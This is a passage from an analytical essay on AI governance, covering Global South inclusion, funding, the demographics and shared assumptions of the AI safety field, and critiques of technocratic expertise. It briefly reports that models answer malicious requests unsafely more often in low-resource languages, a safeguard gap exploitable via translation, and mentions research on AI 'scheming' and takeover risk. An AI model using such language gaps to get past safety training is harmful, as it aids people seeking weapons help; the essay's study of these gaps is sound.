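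LaForge describes governments' priorities, but ministers who want AI quickly may not speak for voters who expect it to harm them. *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper, cites a 2021 poll in which people in lower-income countries distrusted AI the most.

LaForge argues that licences for AI models, or monitoring bodies with intrusive powers, might suit Brussels or Beijing but could threaten human rights and stifle start-ups in Nairobi or Brasília. This is a fair warning against copying the licensing proposals that GovAI researchers and others made in 2023. However, Okolo and Raji describe a 2023 bill from the Robotics Society of Kenya that would require licences for AI and robotics. Critics complained that the bill was too narrow and lacked effective enforcement. The dispute was therefore partly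 about whether the Kenyan state could carry out the plan, which outsiders are badly placed to judge.

AI companies need people to label training data and filter out disturbing material. According to Anthony and colleagues, contract workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines have reviewed hundreds of items a day, some of them horrific, often with little or no counselling. A safety test that measures only the finished model's behaviour will not detect this harm.

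Companies often cite tests in a dozen or more languages as evidence that their models are safe for people who don't speak English. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) checked these claims for individual languages. In one dataset, the Hausa translations fell below the quality threshold set in the dataset's own paper, while Swahili translations from the same process passed comfortably, which suggests that better data is achievable when somebody checks. They also found no native-language examples on self-harm or sexual content in the African-language data they studied.

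Translating English tests won't solve the whole problem. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) studied how models represent harmful requests internally. In the languages it covered, both literal translations and requests using local expressions were only weakly connected to the patterns that models learn from English safety training. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't prove that this weak connection causes unsafe answers.

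Poor coverage of these languages should also worry people who care only about catastrophic risks. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models gave unsafe answers much more often when a malicious request was in a language with little training data. Anyone with translation software can exploit this weakness, including someone in London who wants help with a weapon.

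**Dependence on foreign models.** More than 95% of Tanzania's roads are partly paved dirt. When its government wanted AI to help decide which ones to repair, existing systems failed because their training data came from smooth American and European roads. Anthony and colleagues report that the government and a group of scientists had to label local images by hand and train a new system.

Trade policy can deepen this dependence. GIGA, a German research institute, warns that barriers between the major AI powers make low-income countries highly dependent on the states that lead in AI. Parts of the AI governance field have supported controls on chip exports, mainly with China in mind. A researcher in Accra might have first asked how the controls would affect the price of computing in Ghana.

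These examples show that location can affect which problems people see, but not how often it does, because nobody has given the same question to institutes in London and Nairobi and compared the answers.

### Who speaks for a region?

In *The white saviour industrial complex and global AI governance*, Shamira Ahmed compares Western AI governance to foreign aid in which outsiders appoint themselves as rescuers. In her account, Western governments export their rules as "golden standards", and poorer countries come to rely on foreign experts instead of developing their own. She also warns that a country's delegate may not represent most of its people. In South Africa, she argues, donors support members of a privileged minority who present themselves as the voices of Africans.

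Her essay gives few examples from AI and doesn't name the people or donors she has in mind, so readers can't check the accusation. But her general point is good, and it weakens every count of countries used in this debate as evidence of representation. A conference could invite someone from each of the 118 excluded countries and still hear mostly from people who studied at the same few universities.

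In the Chinese paper *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026) write that inclusive governance depends on "not seats at the table but capability provision". Capability here includes a government's ability to evaluate a model before buying it, build its own datasets and get access to computing power. They count about 260 data centres in Africa, compared with more than 4,400 in the United States.

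Cai and Guan also point out that developing countries have the most influence in bodies whose decisions are least binding. They can win a vote at the UN General Assembly, but the resolution is only a recommendation. They have much less say in technical standards bodies and export control arrangements, which require specialists or admit few members. Developing countries also have different priorities. India wants to shape rules and build its own industry, while small island states mostly need basic infrastructure.

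Cai and Guan work at Fudan University in Shanghai and present China's initiatives favourably, including a planned World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in the same city. China also has cloud services and AI models to offer, so "capability provision" would benefit its companies. Cai and Guan acknowledge concerns about dependence on Chinese technology and recommend contracts that let a country switch suppliers. But a country with no say in which capabilities are provided, and on what terms, will still have to take what it is offered.

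*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) argues that the Global South lacks audits of AI systems mainly because nobody has to pay for them, and that skilled auditors would appear if someone did, so capability need not come first. Its authors carry out such audits, so they would benefit from the funding they recommend. But a funder could easily test their explanation by paying for audits of welfare or credit software in several countries and seeing whether local teams came forward to do them.

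### Has taking part changed anything?

Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding international treaty on AI. Okolo and Raji report that none of the five had signed it by July 2025. These countries may have had little influence on the text, or they may have shaped it and then faced domestic political obstacles to signing. Comparing their proposals with the final text would be a better test of their influence than checking whether they signed.

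The UN has produced clearer results. Its advisory body had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025). In September 2024, the body recommended an international scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments. Within a year, the General Assembly agreed to create both. This shows that a broad group can get new institutions set up, but neither the panel nor the dialogue can compel AI companies to act.

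The series of summits that began in Britain in 2023 reached India in February 2026. Okolo and Raji had welcomed India's turn as host as a sign of a more inclusive approach. The first summit was called the "AI Safety Summit", but India called its meeting the "AI Impact Summit", a name that suits countries more worried about missing out on AI's uses. The Global Network Initiative, which works on human rights in technology, helped run a project alongside the summit on how more people could take part in AI governance. Its *MAP AI Literature Review* (2026) describes the project.

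A new name and a wider guest list can change what governments discuss, but it is much less clear that they changed any rules. *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, judged that every major power had chosen innovation over accountability the year before. If that is right, the host had little chance of getting binding commitments, whatever its own priorities were.

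The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, has an advisory panel with members from about 30 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The panel comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in, so a writer probably has more influence on the report than a national representative does. Okolo was one of the writers of the 2024 interim edition, which had a section on the global AI divide.

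Regional programmes have had more obvious effects on what their own regions write:

- The African Union's 2024 strategy lists risks to African values and the environment as separate categories, covering matters such as electronic waste and the loss of indigenous knowledge. Dozens of experts from the continent contributed to it.
- The Association of Southeast Asian Nations published a guide the same year with case studies and templates that organisations can use to assess their own systems.
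- Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted a declaration in Santiago in 2023 that closely follows UNESCO's principles, and agreed to work towards a regional council on AI.

All three are voluntary, and Okolo and Raji expect differences in wealth and expertise to make the Southeast Asian guide hard to carry out. Research groups are growing alongside them. The Global Center on AI Governance runs an African research observatory, an index that compares countries' AI policies, and an African hub on AI safety, peace and security. As the hub shows, African researchers also work on safety, and not all of them see it as a distraction imported from California.

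Researchers in the established field have also begun to study a wider range of countries. Schwab, Machado and colleagues (2026) produced *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* through a summer programme run by Arcadia Impact, a London organisation. They thank a dozen people by name for checking the findings on particular jurisdictions. Such reviewers can catch a missing law or a wrong date, but they see the findings after someone else has chosen the research questions.

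### Will new money follow old paths?

AI safety funding is growing quickly, and a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued in 2026 that most of it will go to organisations that already have funding. Funders look for publications and a respected employer because these are quick to check, and someone drafting policy unpaid in Nairobi or Jakarta has neither. The writer estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants, and many of them rely on the same networks, so more money would produce more of the same research.

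The essay has no data on applications or rejections, but the mechanism is plausible. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers are short of time, and even an unprejudiced grantmaker needs longer to check an unknown applicant in Lagos than to renew a grant to a familiar institute in Washington.

There is some reason for optimism, because several experimental AI safety projects started in low- and middle-income countries when money was plentiful before FTX collapsed. The writer suggests that funders send scouts to find people, as sports clubs do, and judge their work directly. Funders could also give a fixed sum to a grantmaker in the region and let it choose. That would save the main funder time, but Ahmed's warning would apply to the regional grantmaker.

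### Should the effort go where AI is built?

The best defence of the field's geography is that a few companies in very few places build the most capable models. According to Cai and Guan, American companies received $285.9 billion of the $344.7 billion in private AI investment in 2025. Chatham House, a British think tank, says the United States and China have an outsized influence on AI development and regulation. A researcher who wants Anthropic to test its models more carefully will probably achieve more in San Francisco or Washington than in Dakar, and people in Dakar will also benefit if the tests prevent a catastrophe.

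This is a good reason to locate most work on rules for AI training and company safety tests near the companies and their regulators. But the same argument would also justify the field spending far more than it does now in China, whose companies make the best models that anyone can download.

The argument also depends on those governments being willing to act. Chatham House says the US government has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements and currently prefers to shield it from any regulation. In that case, some of the pressure may have to come from customers. The EU has influenced other countries' laws by setting conditions for access to its market. India or Brazil could try something similar, and smaller countries could agree on common terms for buying AI for schools and hospitals, though they would need their own experts to write those terms.

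Many harms also depend on where people use a model. An engineer in California can't easily tell whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Hausa, or whether a clinic in rural Tanzania has anyone who can overrule a faulty diagnosis. Local researchers can find out, usually for much lower salaries than a frontier AI company pays. Funders could pay for this without taking much away from work on frontier models. Two percent of Coefficient's expected AI spending for 2026 would be about $20 million.

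## How alike are the people in the field?

Critics who call AI safety a "near-monoculture" are mostly complaining that people in the field have similar backgrounds, politics and habits of thought. They worry that people who think alike will make the same mistakes and then take their agreement as evidence that they are right. Hiring from more countries won't bring in many new ideas if everyone learned about AI risk on the same web forum.

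### Whom the surveys cover

The figures that critics quote most often come from a 2024 survey of effective altruists, many of whom work on global health or animal welfare rather than AI. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes a separate 2024 survey of about 125 technical alignment researchers. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives the gender of applicants to MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, with tracks in policy and technical governance. There doesn't seem to be a comparable survey of AI governance researchers alone.

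| | Effective altruists, 2024 | Alignment researchers, 2024 | MATS applicants, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2,078 | About 125 | 1,373 |
| Men | 69% | Nearly 90% | 67% |
| Age | Median 31 | Most under 30 | – |
| Politics | 70% left-leaning, 4.5% right-leaning | About 55% progressive, 4 people conservative | – |

Of the effective altruists surveyed, 75% were white and 10% were Asian. About 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. Nolan and Forlini point out that this profile makes the movement easy to caricature as elitist, and that its politics make it an obvious target for the Trump administration. But there is no list of all effective altruists, so nobody knows how well the respondents represent them, and less committed members probably skip the survey.

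AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, recruited survey respondents through posts on two web forums and promised to donate $40 for each eligible response. Someone shared the survey around AI Safety Camp, a training programme with uncertain funding, and one participant later admitted that they had filled it in partly for the donation and doubted whether "alignment researcher" was the right description. The sample therefore probably includes some beginners, although 18% of respondents said they were helping to lead an alignment organisation.

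AE Studio asked about 250 effective altruists who did not work on technical alignment many of the same questions it had asked alignment researchers, and the two groups differed considerably. About 80% of the effective altruists were progressive, compared with 55% of the alignment researchers. On a standard questionnaire about moral values, both groups cared little for tradition, but the effective altruists scored higher on compassion and the alignment researchers leaned more towards liberty. Critics who use figures about one group to describe the other will therefore describe it inaccurately.

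### What is known about governance

Governance is probably less male than technical safety research. Among 719 people who applied to two earlier rounds of MATS and gave their gender, AI governance was the subject that attracted women most strongly relative to men, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, attracted them least. Men may still have outnumbered women among the governance applicants, because many more men applied overall.

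The share of women among MATS applicants rose in each of the last four cohorts, from 24% to 31%. Over those cohorts, 8.2% of the men and 7.8% of the women met the standard for an offer (MATS estimated this for the first two cohorts). Such a small difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the imbalance seems to arise before anyone applies, so fairer selection can do little to reduce it.

There is little evidence about the field's politics. In its description of a *U.S. AI Policy Program*, GovAI lists places where its staff, alumni and affiliates have worked, including RAND, CSET and the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank. The list doesn't show how many people worked at each. According to the Washington Examiner, the Horizon Institute had placed nine fellows in the offices of Republican members of Congress and six in those of Democrats. That is good evidence that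 both parties accept the fellows, but it doesn't show the fellows' own politics, since they may not share the party of the member they work for.

Better data exists on the opinions of the field's leaders. In February 2026, before an invitation-only summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, the organisers asked attendees for their forecasts, and 59 let them publish the answers. The median estimate of the chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organisers had invited people because they work on these dangers, so high estimates are unsurprising, and we can't infer from them what a typical employee of a governance institute believes.

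The leaders agreed more closely about timing. Half of them gave a year between 2031 and 2036 when asked when there would be an even chance of AI that could fully automate over 90% of jobs. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the middle half of answers to a similar question ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. Part of the difference comes from the wording and the two years between the surveys, but the leaders' answers clearly fall in a much narrower range than those of AI researchers in general. The leaders could still be right, since AI has advanced quickly enough since 2023 to make the later dates look doubtful.

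### How people come to think alike

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how the AI safety community holds together in a 2024 article for the journal *First Monday*. They open with an imaginary computer science student who wants to do some good. The student joins a campus group, reads books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds web forums about the future of AI. These lead the student to take a job building language models at a technology company. In the evenings the student reads safety papers on the same forums. By then, one community has given the student a problem to work on, a reading list, a career plan and a standard for judging new research.

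Ahmed and colleagues call this an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities, and it isn't hard to see how each could make members more alike:

- **Career advice and web forums.** Advisers direct people who already accept the case for AI risk towards jobs where they will work with others who accept it. On the forums, newcomers learn which arguments the regulars respect.
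- **Forecasting.** Putting a probability on everything makes disagreements precise. It also favours people who are comfortable with numbers, and a guess that many people repeat can start to look like data.
- **Research papers.** Authors build on one another's definitions and scenarios, so a doubtful assumption in an early paper can spread to many later ones.
- **Prize competitions.** Prizes bring in outsiders, but the organisers choose the question and the judges.

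Some of these activities can also counter conformity, as the effective altruism movement's contest for criticism of itself did. Ahmed and colleagues studied only this community, so their research can't show that it is more uniform than others. Economists also share methods and mentors, and the AI ethics researchers in Roytburg and Miller's data also wrote mostly with others in AI ethics.

Fellowships probably strengthen the effect in governance. Christopher Clay went through more than 600 profiles of participants in nine AI safety and governance fellowships, including GovAI's. About a fifth had done at least one other fellowship, and the share was close to a third for both ERA and the Talos Network. Clay complains that this wastes places. Several programmes are also choosing the same people, which suggests that they look for similar things.

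### Outside the university

Universities have plenty of conformity of their own, but academics who submit a paper to a journal usually have to satisfy some reviewers who don't share their assumptions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how much of AI safety research has moved out of reach of such people. (Coefficient Giving funds both Transformer and a lot of that research.)

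The researchers had good reasons to leave. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, recalls that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Universities can't afford to train the largest models. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time for someone who expects human-level AI in a few years. The reviews aren't always good, either. So many overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT that ICML, a major machine learning conference, has condemned the practice.

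Many safety researchers post their work on LessWrong, a web forum popular with rationalists, where they can get detailed comments within days. The AI Alignment Forum is more selective. It admits people who have earned the trust of existing members, and working on alignment for a living isn't enough. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, one common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

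Transformer gives two examples of the problems this causes. Language researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the academic literature and "rediscover" existing methods. Another group of scientists compared research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. They fear that a small, overlapping set of authors, who already expect AI to go rogue, will read too much into ambiguous behaviour, as researchers did with the apes.

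*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* includes a small check of how often outsiders verify alignment research. Its author, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, read ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations or remaining risks. The sample is very small, and Navaie classified the papers alone. He calculates that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%, which would still be low for a field whose findings may determine whether a company releases a dangerous model.

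All of this evidence concerns technical research. Lawyers and political scientists who work on AI governance can publish in ordinary journals, though many institutes prefer to release reports themselves because ministers won't wait a year for a journal to publish them. Work released this way can still be reviewed. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a study estimating that, under certain assumptions, AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1%. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the study and gave similar median estimates, all with a lot of uncertainty. Their agreement is more reassuring if they reached it independently.

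### When fifty opinions are worth two

Suppose 50 experts each estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and each is typically wrong by 10 percentage points. If their errors are unrelated, the high and low guesses mostly cancel out, and the average is typically wrong by only 1.4 points. If the experts all relied on the same mistaken paper, they will tend to err in the same direction, and averaging can't remove the error they share.

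Statisticians measure the overlap by the correlation between two experts' errors, written ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. A panel of n equally accurate experts is worth this many independent opinions:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Fifty experts with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 50 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.5), or 1.96, independent people, and their average is typically wrong by about 7 points. Recruiting more experts of the same kind hardly helps, because at this correlation even a million of them would be equivalent to no more than two independent people.

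| Panel of 50 experts | Independent opinions it is worth | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 50 | 1.4 points |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 8.5 | 3.4 points |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 2.0 | 7.1 points |
| Two groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group and 0.1 between them | 3.2 | 5.6 points |

The last row shows the benefit of replacing half the panel with people from a different background, assuming the newcomers are as accurate as the people they replace. Outside opinions help only if the outsiders know enough about the subject. If the newcomers' typical error were twice that of the people they replace, the simple average would be wrong by nearly 9 points, which is worse than with the original panel.

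Nobody has measured this correlation among AI governance experts, and 0.5 is only an illustration. But experts can err in the same direction. GovAI researchers helped collect expert forecasts about AI and biological risk, and found that models had already passed some thresholds that the experts hadn't expected them to reach until after 2030. Averaging forecasts that are all too slow gives another forecast that is too slow. In this case the shared error made AI look less dangerous than it was, so critics shouldn't assume that a like-minded group will always exaggerate the danger.

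The calculation is about errors, and agreement is an indirect guide to those, since people can also agree because they are right. Demographic figures are even more indirect. A man and a woman who took the same fellowship and trust the same forecasts may make nearly identical mistakes, while a nuclear inspector and a programmer who are both white men may not.

Some evidence links people's backgrounds to their opinions. In an earlier round of the *EA Survey*, respondents who were male, white, younger or more involved in the movement were more likely to favour longtermist causes. AE Studio also found that male and female alignment researchers differed on basic questions, including whether the work needs an engineering background. These correlations suggest that a field with different members would choose somewhat different priorities, but they don't show which group was mistaken.

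### What likeness is good for

People who share assumptions don't have to keep debating them. A team designing an audit of dangerous capabilities would make little progress if it reargued every week whether AI could be dangerous. For about a decade, hardly anyone studied the problem except a small group of friends, who trusted one another and could exchange half-finished ideas quickly. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently hired a team, told Transformer that choosing someone he already knows saves him the work of vetting a stranger. Hiring acquaintances does save work, but it also means the field keeps hiring the same sort of person.

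People who share these assumptions still disagree about a lot. Roughly two-thirds of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey supported pausing or slowing AI development, but the rest did not. People who think AI could kill everyone disagree bitterly about whether to work for the companies building it. At the 2026 summit, some leaders thought researchers were getting alignment under control, while others thought current models were already misaligned in ways that would be disastrous in more capable ones.

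The leaders also worry about more than runaway machines, the field's founding concern. Of the 59 who answered, 43 wanted more effort on the danger of a few people using AI to seize power, and on balance the group leaned slightly towards less effort on the danger of AI taking over by itself. One critic called the summit an echo chamber because the organisers had recommended essays on human power grabs to attendees, some of whom had not yet answered. The organisers replied that attendees' own votes soon decided which essays appeared first, and that many people had thought about the question long before. Either way, the field's priorities can change, but it is less clear that its members changed their minds independently.

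AE Studio found that people misjudged their own communities. Alignment researchers generally did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. Only about a quarter of the effective altruists agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, but they predicted that more than 40% would. Opinion was more varied than members realised, which is partly good news for the field, but a mistaken belief about what everyone else thinks can also keep doubters quiet. The effective altruists' guesses also matched the pattern of funding better than their actual opinions did, and AE Studio suggests that they may have mistaken big funders' views for the movement's.

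The field has also grown so quickly that surveys from early 2024 are out of date. Applications to GovAI's main fellowship rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025. GovAI took 81 fellows that year, or about one for every 220 applications. With so many applicants, it could choose a very varied group, or one that resembled its existing staff even more closely than before. Its research has become more varied, and now includes an experiment on how AI affects lawyers' productivity and a comparison of the cost of data centres in America and the United Arab Emirates.

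### Recruiting people who disagree

Conservatives are the most obviously underrepresented group, since AE Studio found only six among roughly 375 respondents. In *Making a conservative case for alignment*, published just after the 2024 election, AE Studio's staff described months of meetings with Republican congressional staff and think tanks. They said their listeners took the danger seriously once they understood the technology, and called for more "genuine conservatives" to make the case. They named no politician who had changed position. They also reported interest in a huge government research programme, and admitted that it would support the kind of work their own company does. The Pentagon's later attacks on effective altruism suggest that any goodwill from those meetings did not spread far.

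The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank in Washington, trains conservatives through its own fellowship, whose first class finished in July 2025. The *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* had 20 places in summer 2026 and has since become the *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship*, which is open to congressional staff and officials as well as researchers. Its sessions cover energy, competition with China, jobs, and the effects of AI on children and families. Fellows who start from those topics may be more useful as a check on the field than a few conservatives who came through the field's usual training. They will have their own blind spots, and one of the speakers is the chief technology officer of Palantir, a big defence contractor.

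Other programmes look for people from different professions or for more women. Mila (2025), an AI research institute in Montreal, started a six-month policy fellowship with 13 people to bring other academic disciplines into AI policy. GovAI tried a mentorship scheme for women and has added a fellowship track for people with experience in areas such as communications and fundraising. UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, runs a Women in AI Fellowship that covers military uses of AI. Posts listed on the Effective Altruism Forum under *building the field of ai safety* include one about a workshop for experienced professionals who want to change careers, and an announcement that Kairos, a group that develops talent for AI safety, has raised $50 million.

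Few of these efforts have measurable results yet. The clearest change is the rising share of women at MATS, and MATS says it can't tell whether its own efforts or a wider change in who applies caused the rise. About 60% of GovAI's fellows have settled into longer-term work in AI governance a year after finishing, which shows that the fellowship leads to careers but not whether it brings in new opinions.

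Keeping people may be as hard as recruiting them. Of the 79 effective altruists who described themselves as right of centre in 2022, about 85% could not be matched to a response in the 2024 survey, compared with about 75% of those on the left. The difference is small and rests on few people, and many of the missing may have skipped the survey. Of the people on the left who could be matched, about a quarter had moved to the centre-left. Fellowships could learn more by asking their fellows the same questions about AI on the first day and again a year later. If the fellows' answers move towards those of the staff, recruiting from new places will improve the field's judgement less than one would expect from the intake figures.

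## Does the field leave too much to experts?

Critics who call the AI governance field technocratic object when the specialists who assess what models can do also choose what AI policy should aim for, when their calculations contain moral judgements that readers can't see, and when they take their conclusions to officials and donors without involving the public. Few of these critics object to the assessments themselves, such as whether a model could help someone design a virus. Hiring more varied experts would not fully answer the complaint, because the new experts would also be unelected.

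### The argument of *Democratising Risk*

The most detailed version of the charge comes from Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*. It is a later version of the 2021 paper that, according to private warnings, could have cost them funding. They argue that research on existential risk grew up around a "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs:

- People should explore ways of becoming "posthuman", with much longer and richer lives (transhumanism).
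- The best outcome is the one with the most well-being in total, so adding more happy people makes the world better (total utilitarianism).
- In at least some situations, we ought to do whatever is best for the very distant future (strong longtermism).

These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers anything that would permanently stop humanity from reaching "technological maturity", roughly the highest achievable level of productivity and control over nature. Both a nuclear war that killed everyone and a fair society that lasted a billion years without inventing much would qualify. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put those two futures in the same category. They cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They acknowledge that an unusual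 view can be correct but think it is risky to rely on one when speaking for all of humanity.

Cremer and Kemp also think the field's calculations hide moral judgements. An expected-value estimate multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability. In one of Bostrom's examples, there is a 1% chance that the future could contain 10⁵⁴ people. Cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would then save 0.01 × 10⁵⁴ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³² lives on average, far more than the 8 billion people alive today. This answer depends on whether never being born is as bad as dying, and on whether simulated people count, since people usually reach numbers this large by assuming that most people will live as computer simulations. These are moral questions, and a minister who sees only the final figure won't know that whoever made the estimate has already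 answered them.

Cremer and Kemp also complain that the field analyses risk too crudely. Climate scientists study a hazard such as a storm, the people exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and the harm that the response itself might do. Existential risk researchers usually look for a single hazard that could kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp say this approach favours speculative dangers such as AI over climate change, because nobody can yet rule out every way an imagined system might cause extinction.

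Cremer and Kemp also accuse the field of assuming that nobody can stop a powerful technology for long. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the next century, but recommends research on making advanced AI safe rather than efforts to delay it. A British think tank gave similar advice to policymakers. Cremer and Kemp point to the 1976 treaty against weather warfare as evidence that governments can give up a dangerous technology. Their criticism fits the field less well now that many AI safety researchers support a pause or a slowdown.

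Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for involving the public. Everyone has a stake in humanity's future, so researchers need a compelling reason to exclude anyone's views. A diverse group should make fewer mistakes than a uniform one, even if its members know less individually. And voters, who would suffer the consequences of extreme measures, can block them. As evidence, Cremer and Kemp say that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely.

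They want researchers to state their moral and empirical assumptions, to study how likely extinction is separately from how bad it would be, and to adopt newer risk assessment methods from fields such as climate science. They also want the field to recruit people who think differently and to submit its policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens for approval.

Institutes could easily state their assumptions. Asking them to wait for citizens' approval demands much more, and the reasons for it are weaker. Adding less knowledgeable people improves a group's judgement only if their errors aren't too large, as the example of the fifty experts showed. Voters' caution can also be a mistake. Cremer and Kemp mention complaints that the public is far too risk-averse about nuclear power, and Germany burned more coal than it would have if it had kept its nuclear plants open. Longtermists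 would add that future people have the most at stake and can't vote.

The paper is about existential risk research, and someone who drafts rules on chip exports needn't hold any of the three beliefs. But hidden value judgements are a problem in ordinary AI policy too.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Suppose a company wants to release a model with strong biology skills. Testers estimate that releasing it would add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, or 100 expected deaths a year. Economists estimate that the model would speed up medical research enough to save 300 lives a year. On these invented figures, release would be expected to save more lives than it takes.

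Experts should produce the estimates, but the figures don't settle whether to release the model, because people can reasonably give extra weight to a disaster that kills a million at once, or object that the victims never agreed to a gamble from which the company profits. If the true chance could be as high as 1 in 1,000, expected deaths could rise to 1,000 a year, and the same calculation could then favour holding the model back. This uncertainty creates another political choice, which is whether the company must show that the model is safe or the government must show that it is dangerous.

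*The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper about AI in public spaces, proposes a division of labour that would suit this case. Residents would have power over objectives and acceptable risks, and experts would make technical decisions within those limits.

AI companies currently make many of these choices themselves. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the *California Law Review*, examines the constitution Anthropic wrote to guide its Claude models and concludes that the document leaves the decisions to Anthropic. The paper argues that such a thorough document can make matters worse by appearing to settle questions that should stay open to public debate. Governance institutes have much less power, but one that recommends a maximum acceptable risk could still say whose risk tolerance it used and show how its advice would change if people were twice as cautious.

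### An elite project or a mass movement?

Campos and Schiff trace the public's small role partly to how early researchers framed AI risk. (Campos founded SaferAI, so he is criticising his own field.) Climate and animal welfare campaigners presented their causes as social problems, and ordinary people could help by protesting or eating less meat. AI safety researchers presented theirs as technical puzzles, which left people who weren't computer scientists with little to do.

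The field has less bargaining power because it lacks a mass movement. Campos and Schiff describe how Henry Spira, an animal welfare campaigner, talked regularly with employees at companies such as Revlon while threatening the companies with hostile advertisements and demonstrations. AI safety groups have had plenty of friendly talks with companies, but they can rarely threaten them with angry customers. Radical protesters can also make moderate demands look more reasonable, though researchers still dispute how often this helps. A movement with thousands of small donors would also have suffered less when FTX collapsed.

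Close ties to powerful people also have advantages. They helped the Center for AI Safety get the chief executives of nearly every leading AI company to sign its 2023 statement about extinction. Campos and Schiff also think AI safety may most resemble other expert-led efforts, such as nuclear safety, so a mass movement may not be the only way to succeed.

But working through powerful people can provoke resistance. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Richard Ngo (2024) described the AI safety community as "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, and favour people who share its worries when giving out jobs and grants. He didn't accuse anyone of selfishness, but outsiders can't see motives, so they often judge a group by how much power it gains. He also expected the struggles over AI to become fiercer.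 The attacks on effective altruism from the White House and the Pentagon fit his prediction, although the attackers also had other reasons to oppose regulation.

Ngo wanted the community to think more about politics and society. He suggested informing the public, preventing anyone from gaining too much power through AI, and caring more about whether officials are competent than whether they already worry about AI. He also warned that people who consider it their job to ensure a good outcome will be tempted to control everyone else. One reader complained that Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, had said too little about his employer's pursuit of power.

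By 2026 some people wanted a much broader movement. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* ("normies" are ordinary people outside the community) argues that relying on a few well-connected experts hasn't worked, and that populists and industry lobbyists have filled the gap. A March protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew at most a couple of hundred people. The article recommends allying with people who worry about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, says that whichever organised groups turn up will shape what Congress does about AI.

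Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that such a coalition would drop extinction risk, because the demands that rally a crowd don't necessarily make good policy. He told Transformer that he had no solution to the knowledge gap between insiders and everyone else. He thinks the field's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. The Center for AI Safety faced this risk after it hired John Sherman, a former video producer, to lead its public engagement. It parted ways with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he talked about burning down AI labs. He said he regretted the wording.

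A mass movement wouldn't necessarily make the field less technocratic. Sherman, whose main concern is extinction, describes popular issues as "side roads to get to the destination". Voters who join because of those issues are supporting a goal that experts chose before asking them, whereas Cremer and Kemp's proposal would let them reject that goal.

### The case for relying on experts

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. He thinks advocates haven't shown why AI needs this extra source of legitimacy, and that public participation would duplicate the work of existing institutions. It would also take a lot of time and money, which he says leads to injustices. For example, a retired lawyer can attend four days of meetings more easily than a single parent who works nights. He also argues that participants would overlook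 some moral problems, and that participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that make people demand it. He would rather make the agencies that carry out collective decisions more democratic.

Some supporters of participation accept part of this. *Power to the People?* (2022) says that exercises run by companies can't replace democratic politics. But *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) calls eight common sceptical arguments misconceptions, while granting that democratizing AI may have real drawbacks. On cost, *The urban right to AI* replies that cities already pay to consult residents about physical infrastructure, and could spend more on consultation where an AI system is riskier.

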